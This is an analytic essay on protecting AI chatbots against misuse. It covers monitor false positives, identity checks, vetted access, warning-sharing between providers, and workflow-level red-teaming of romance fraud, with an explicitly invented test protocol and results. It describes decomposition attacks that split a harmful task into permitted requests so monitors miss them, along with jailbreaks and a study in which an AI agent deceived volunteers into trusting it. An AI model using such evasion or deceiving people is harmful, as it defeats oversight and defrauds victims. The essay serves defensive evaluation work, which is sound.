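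The timing results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose each monitor's alarm threshold on the same transcripts they used to score it. When they fixed the thresholds on separate transcripts, the timely share on split tasks fell by about 12 points on average for the main monitor model. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and other models decided where the harm began. Each transcript also contains the entire task, so the monitors never had to find the pieces among a user's other conversations or those of millions of other users.

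### Why most flagged users would be innocent

Malicious activity was far more common in these tests than it is likely to be on a real service. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. A provider has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 80% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of flagged users who are malicious is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 100}{0.8 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{80}{10{,}079} \approx 0.8\%.$$

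The monitor flags about 10,079 people, and 9,999 of them have done nothing wrong. Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help.

| Assumption | Malicious users flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| The monitor catches every malicious user | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| The monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
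| The monitor wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the benchmark's limit | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |

Cutting wrongful flags to a tenth makes each flag about nine times as likely to be right, while catching the last 20 malicious users barely changes that likelihood. A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless users would be useless for deciding whom to ban, even if its AUC were high.

A provider therefore can't treat a flag as proof. It can use flags to decide whose conversations staff should read, but at ten minutes per person, 10,079 reviews take about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. Reviewers will also make mistakes, especially with people like the bookkeeper, whose conversations may look innocent even when read in full. A milder response, such as switching flagged users to a more cautious model, would harm each innocent person less than a ban, but thousands of them would still get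 a worse service.

### What would identity checks add?

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that a provider that can't link requests to one person cannot achieve both strong protection and few wrongful blocks by monitoring requests alone. To achieve both, it needs other information, most obviously its users' identities.

In their study of user histories, Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace a person's requests to a stable account. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make this assumption more realistic, and point to banking, where US and EU laws require firms to identify their customers. An AI company could rely partly on the checks behind a bank card instead of collecting documents itself. That would be less intrusive, but it would exclude people without a bank account and wouldn't help with free services.

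The loss of privacy comes from combining the checks with monitoring. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and when an account is verified, these questions become a record about a named person. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and caution against concluding from high AUCs that such monitors are ready to control real traffic. Keeping only each user's 30 most suspicious requests would reduce the amount of stored text but not necessarily its sensitivity, since a nurse's questions about overdoses would be more likely to be kept than her questions about holidays.

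Checking everyone's identity seems out of proportion when the provider expects 100 malicious users in a million. Identity checks are easier to justify for the few abilities that could do serious damage.

### Vetted access for sensitive work

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that organisations already have to apply for access to Claude Mythos, and that OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September. OpenAI planned a broad release but kept the strongest hacking abilities for a limited group of testers.

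Vetting also makes monitoring easier. If 5,000 approved users can use an ability and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have only 50 innocent people to review. Staff can also compare each user's activity with the purpose stated in their application. A security firm that said it would test its clients' networks should be able to name the client.

One reason to release a model cautiously is that the company can't foresee every use of it in a larger chain. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

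That release also shows the drawbacks of vetting when a government decides who gets access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. Two weeks earlier, the administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline. Anthropic then got permission to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

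Nationality is a poor guide to intent. A rule based on nationality would cut off a foreign hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Choosing customers also affects competition, because approved firms can find and fix flaws with a tool that their rivals can't buy.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action against Anthropic. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, he said it showed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so its research wasn't disinterested. But if Stamos is right, the restriction deprived defenders of a useful model and did little to hinder attackers.

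A company can avoid some of these problems by publishing its criteria, deciding quickly and letting rejected applicants appeal. The investigators at Hugging Face, for example, needed help during a break-in, when even a week's wait for approval would have been too long. Vetting also works only for abilities that a company can single out as sensitive, such as advanced hacking or virology. A company could hardly vet users for ordinary tasks such as writing cover letters.

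### Sharing warnings between companies

If an attacker uses several providers, each can monitor only the requests it receives. In their advisory on the copying of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to models.

Copying a model may be easier to recognise than most harmful tasks because it can involve millions of requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an operation that the company identified and stopped on its own service. The earliest activity it found dated from the first week of July. The bookkeeper needs to send only a few requests to each company, so each would have much less to compare.

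Whether sharing flags would help depends on how companies use them. Suppose all the million users in the example use chatbots from the same two companies, whose monitors are equally accurate and make independent errors. If the companies act only when both monitors flag someone, they catch 64 malicious users and wrongly flag about 100 others, so 39% of the flags are right. If they act when either monitor flags someone, they catch 96 malicious users but wrongly flag about 19,900 others.

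Real errors wouldn't be independent, because a virologist who looks suspicious to one monitor will probably look suspicious to the other. Requiring two flags would therefore help less than in the example, and it wouldn't help at all if one company's staff trusted the other's warning instead of examining the evidence themselves.

Sharing also makes mistaken bans more harmful, because a user who could normally switch to a competitor may be unable to if the companies share a list of banned users. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that staff have investigated, as OpenAI did when it warned Anthropic about banned users, or by describing a scheme without naming the people involved.

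Competitors may be cautious about sharing detailed warnings, which can reveal who their customers are and what they use the models for. Companies could also use a shared blacklist to exclude a customer or a smaller rival that resells access. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could set common rules for what counts as evidence and how a flagged user can appeal. Without outside oversight, though, users and smaller companies would have to trust three of the largest competitors to apply those rules fairly.

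Even perfect cooperation between providers would cover only the requests sent to them. If the bookkeeper uses an open-weight model on his own computer to forge a reference, no provider has a record of it to share.

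## What would testing a whole workflow involve, and who could do it?

A provider sees only the requests that reach it, but a tester who plays the offender, using the same models, tools and helpers, sees the whole fraud. Several research groups have called for tests that go beyond the model, though most propose something narrower than testing a whole workflow.

### Who has called for wider tests?

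In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI want red teams to look beyond the model to the product and the system around it, which includes monitoring, engineers and users. They would test products against specific safety rules instead of abstract ethical principles, and give attackers in tests realistic means. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot should get a limited number of requests, because the company can ban the attacker, while one with an open-weight model should be free to retrain it.

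Wang and colleagues also warn against trusting scores. A team that finds one jailbreak and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 attacks that don't work, it will report 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable.

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start from the harm someone might cause and work backwards to the ways of causing it. In one operation, the team connected a jailbroken language model to speech software so that it could hold a spoken scam conversation. This showed that the parts worked together, but the team didn't report measuring whether anyone would fall for the scam. Bullwinkel and colleagues want to make attacks cost more than they earn, and don't expect to make any product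 unbreakable.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose the broadest programme in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Its "micro" level covers the model, and its "macro" level covers the system through seven stages, from first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the red team should ask whether the project needs AI at all. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, when it is too late to question the plan.

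Testers found problematic behaviour in all six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, but no developer decided to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

These groups differ most on what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues mainly count breaches of the product's safety rules, though they also advise testers to look for harms that the rules overlook. Their definition makes grading clear, but none of the bookkeeper's four documents breaks a rule by itself. Microsoft's approach suits composed outputs better, because a tester who starts from the stolen payroll will ask what the thief needed.

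None of these papers sets out a test for a chain of products from different companies. Wang and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues' finding that safe models can be dangerous together, but they still propose testing one product and its surroundings. Majumdar and colleagues come closest. They propose centres that would pass reports of flaws to every affected organisation, and call for tools that "track vulnerabilities across system boundaries". But in a fraud that combines outputs from several products, every product may have worked as intended, leaving such a centre with no flaw to report.

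### A real study of romance fraud

The closest thing to a workflow test with people is a study of romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with a victim over weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff made first contact with targets and built their trust, while senior staff handled the money. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily.

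The researchers then tested the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person with six hours' training in the same tactics. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partner persuaded four (18%).

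Whether chance could explain a gap of six people depends on how many volunteers obeyed both partners. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who obeyed the human partner also obeyed the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app. The trust ratings are stronger evidence, because volunteers rated the AI higher by a margin that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.007).

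Gressel and colleagues also ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, checking each message separately. Llama Guard 3 had caught 97.6% of tax scams in the same format, but it flagged only 2% of the romance conversations, and the researchers judged those flags to be mistaken. None of the three tools correctly flagged any of the romance conversations. The messages were friendly but led toward a scam.

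The study is less useful for judging a model maker's next release, because it compares an AI with a person. A real gang already has staff, translation software and older chatbots, and the maker needs to know what its new model would add to these. The study also stopped well before anyone lost money, as did the phishing study, which ended at a click.

### How could someone test an invented fraud?

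Suppose a public institute wants to know what a new chatbot would add to romance fraud. This protocol and all its numbers are invented.

The institute first describes the offenders as four people with $5,000 and eight weeks who don't speak their targets' language. The testers may use only what such a group could get, which includes older chatbots, open-weight models and translation software, but not help from the new model's engineers.

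Next, the testers list the steps of the fraud: creating a profile, finding people who reply, keeping up a conversation, translating it, and asking for money. For each step, they note which existing tools can do it and where the group loses time or makes mistakes, because a better model could help the group there.

Before anyone uses the new model, the institute sets the baseline by writing down which tools are permitted, what training the testers receive and what counts as success. Otherwise, the testers could make the new model look dangerous by comparing it with poor alternatives, or harmless by comparing it with unusually good ones. The institute then randomly assigns 30 teams to attempt the fraud under three conditions. Ten teams work without the new model, ten use it as the public would, and ten use it with its safeguards switched off. With only one team per condition, the result could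 depend on one person's skill at deception.

The targets are adults who have agreed to join a study of online relationships and to learn some details only afterwards. Gressel and colleagues had their ethics board's approval for a similar arrangement. They screened volunteers for severe distress, reviewed the chats twice a day, set rules for stopping, and told everyone the truth at the end. The institute could do the same, but let participants ignore their partner whenever they liked, as real targets can. It could also give each participant $50 to keep and have the partner ask for some of it, since sending money is a more serious decision than installing an app. The institute would return anything participants sent.

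The new model's maker agrees to the test but isn't told which accounts belong to the testers, so that its monitoring works as usual. When the maker would suspend an account, the institute records this and adds the time it would take to replace the account.

| Invented result | Without the new model | Public version | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who sent money | 28 of 700 (4%) | 56 of 700 (8%) | 63 of 700 (9%) |
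| Staff time per participant | 3 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Cost of tools per participant | $1 | $3 | $3 |
| Teams flagged before they asked for money | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Monitoring off |

The public version raises the fraud's success rate by four percentage points, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 6.5 if the participants' decisions are independent. If the first two columns had been equal, this fraud would have given the maker little reason to restrict the model.

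The effect of the safeguards is the difference in success rate between the public version and the version without them. The safeguards seem to lower the success rate by one percentage point, but the margin of error is about three points either way.

In this example, the time saved matters more than the higher success rate. In 3,000 hours, the group can approach 1,000 people and find 40 victims without the model, or approach 3,000 and find 240 with it. If most of the gain comes from speed, limiting how many strangers a new account can contact may help more than additional refusals.

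The costs show whether offenders would want to use the model. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for model access, which was the main obstacle to full automation. Cutting a model's price to a tenth without lowering its success rate could therefore change the crime more than making the model more persuasive.

The detection results also show who can intervene. If the chatbot's provider flags three teams and the dating platform could have flagged eight, the platform is the better place to invest.

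The institute should repeat the test when a much better model appears. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, criticises red-teaming because it is often episodic, with testers applying different pressure to different versions. Each new round should include both the original baseline and an updated one, so that a gradual increase can still be detected.

### How would the results fit into a safety case?

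A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary chatbot that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold. It rests on narrower claims, such as that the test requests represent what offenders would ask, that the red team is more competent than the offenders, and that the developer can correct a problem within a month.

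For evidence, a red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long this takes. The developer then estimates the uplift, in expected damage per year, as

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage per success, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time offenders spend. The chance of success after time $t$ is $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ with the protected chatbot and $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ without it.

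The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose an offender with an unrestricted chatbot makes $Q$ requests per day and has a chance of success of $p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$ after $r$ requests. With safeguards, he reaches the same chance later, after also spending time $E(r)$ on getting past them:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

For this equation, Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that offenders send the protected chatbot the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unrestricted one, but need longer to get answers. People who split up a task don't behave like this. The fraud teams ask for translations and friendly replies, so $E(r)$ may be close to zero for them even if a jailbreak would take an expert seven hours. A safety case based only on jailbreak times would then overstate the protection the safeguards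 provide.

The institute's test would fill this gap by measuring success directly in all three versions. A log of the testers' requests would also show whether the developer's set of harmful requests is representative of what offenders ask for. If the successful teams rarely asked for anything in that set, the claim that it is representative would be false.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. With 1,000 attempts, the invented chatbot adds 40 victims. But if offenders use the time they save to make 3,000 attempts, it adds 200. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them cautious. A cautious developer would let $a$ rise as each attempt takes less time.

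Some parts of the argument are harder to repair. Clymer and colleagues say that a safety case is difficult to make when there are many routes to harm or when the harm happens fast, and fraud has many routes. The developer in their safety case also relies on fixing jailbreaks promptly. In one of their simulations, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left time to act. A fraud composed of permitted answers involves no jailbreak to fix, so the developer would have to change its monitoring or restrict access.

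### Would such tests be practical?

If each of the five steps has ten possible tools, there are 100,000 different chains. Nobody could test them all, but a tester who starts from the baseline and changes one step at a time needs to test only 46. The tester can skip most of these, because a new model that translates no better than a free one will add little at that step. This approach can miss combinations that work only when two steps change together. Testers can draw some of those combinations from documented cases and screen others with little effort on simulated targets, though simulated targets are poor evidence of how people would react.

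The ethical limits are more serious. Gressel and colleagues recorded no cases of distress, but one volunteer described the contact as "almost addictive", and another wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". A test with 2,100 people over eight weeks would probably hurt some of them. Scammers prefer lonely people, whom an ethics board should be most reluctant to admit, so the test would produce the least evidence about those at greatest risk. For weapons, nobody can carry out the whole workflow, and testers have to use harmless substitutes, as the laboratory trial with novices did.

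A test would also produce working instructions for fraud. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code and the scam playbook for this reason. An institute could publish success rates and keep the methods private, but this would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

The test would cost $350,000 before planning and supervision. Of this, $210,000 would go to the 2,100 participants, if each receives $50 in pay on top of the $50 gift, and $140,000 would cover the teams' 3,500 hours at $40 an hour. For comparison, one part of the automated attack search on GPT-6 Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A leading company could afford a few such tests a year, but not one for every update and every kind of harm. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 8% from one of 9% would cost far more, because the institute would need about 12,000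 participants per version.

Even an expensive test would be somewhat artificial, because the testers aren't criminals and the money at stake is a $50 gift rather than someone's savings. The 8% is therefore weak evidence of how many real targets would pay. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy, because all three share the same artificial conditions. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers describe how the test differs from reality, including differences in skill, resources and motivation.

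These limits are a good reason to keep model-level tests as the first layer. They are cheap enough to repeat for every version, and if a chatbot plans the whole fraud on request, they can reveal the problem without 2,100 volunteers. Feffer and colleagues call existing evaluations "necessary but perhaps insufficient", which seems right. Model-level tests can also show where to spend money on workflow tests. A workflow test is worth considering when the new model clearly beats the best unguarded model at a step that holds offenders back.

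### Who could run the tests and act on them?

No single company controls the whole workflow behind a composed fraud, so none is clearly responsible for testing it. Each participant sees a different part of the workflow and can respond in a different way.

| Who | What they see | What they could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Requests to its own model | Change safeguards, monitoring or access | Doesn't see the other tools |
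| Business building on a model | Its own customers and the product's purpose | Limit the product to that purpose | May itself be dishonest |
| Dating or messaging platform | Profiles, contact patterns and complaints | Slow down or remove accounts | Loses sight of people who move elsewhere |
| Bank | The payment and its recipient | Delay or question a transfer | Sees the fraud only at the end |
| Public institute | Every step of its own tests | Compare models from different companies | Can't change any of the products |

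The model maker knows its model best, but it benefits from a reassuring result and has little access to its competitors' unrestricted models. A business that builds on the model can notice when a customer uses a translation service to court 50 people. But such a business can also be the offender, like the Chinese studio that ran dating apps full of invented people.

Platforms can act early, but according to the insiders, scammers soon move promising targets to encrypted messaging apps. Although a bank acts later, it doesn't need to know whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. If a warning call from the bank stopped half of all payments, it would save 120 of the 240 victims in the invented example. A perfect safeguard on the new chatbot would save 200. Fraudsters could undo much of that by finding a better open-weight model, but the bank's call would still work.

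A public institute is probably best placed to run the test, because it can examine several companies' models under the same conditions and doesn't sell any of them. It would need model makers to provide access, and platforms and banks to describe recent frauds to keep the baseline realistic. Each company would still be responsible for its own product. If the institute finds that a chatbot triples the reach of a fraud, the maker shouldn't be able to dismiss the result because every answer followed its rules.

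### What do current rules require?

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the rules discussed here. It requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance. CSET considers the code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

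The chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but providers must still consider some of what surrounds the model. Recital (b) extends the assessment, where reasonably foreseeable, to "other software into which the model may be integrated". Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of risk, including "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems". Measure 7.3 also requires providers to explain to the EU's AI Office their assumptions about "how the model would be used and integrated into AI systems".

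Companies that sign the code therefore have to think about combinations, but they don't have to test a whole workflow. Measure 3.2 lists red-teaming, simulations and "human uplift studies" only as examples of suitable methods. Words such as "integrated" and "interactions" fit an agent connected to other software better than a person who copies text between windows. A regulator could read these words more broadly, since the code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

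The size of the harm is another obstacle. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market. The code's category of harmful manipulation covers the "targeting [of] large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". One false bookkeeper clearly falls outside this. Romance fraud on an industrial scale might qualify, but a company could reply that older models are already capable of it, as Gressel and colleagues' results suggest.

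The code would help an outside institute get the two model versions that the invented test needs. Under Measure 3.5, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. According to the European Commission, the signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a common protocol for workflow tests.

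Britain's AI Security Institute has published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards*, which Clymer and colleagues used for their safety case. Under these principles, a developer first specifies the offender and the harm, then describes its safeguards, tests them and argues from the evidence. The developer could choose an offender who combines several models, but Clymer and colleagues' example concerns the safeguards of a single chatbot.

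The American guidance covered here also focuses on individual systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Majumdar and colleagues explain that the cybersecurity agency CISA treats AI red-teaming as part of the wider testing and evaluation of software.

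California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. As adopted, the act excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. Combined harm can therefore count if the model contributed materially, and a workflow test could show whether it did. But the act covers only risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Romance fraud takes money from one victim at a time, so even a very large operation would probably fall outside the act.
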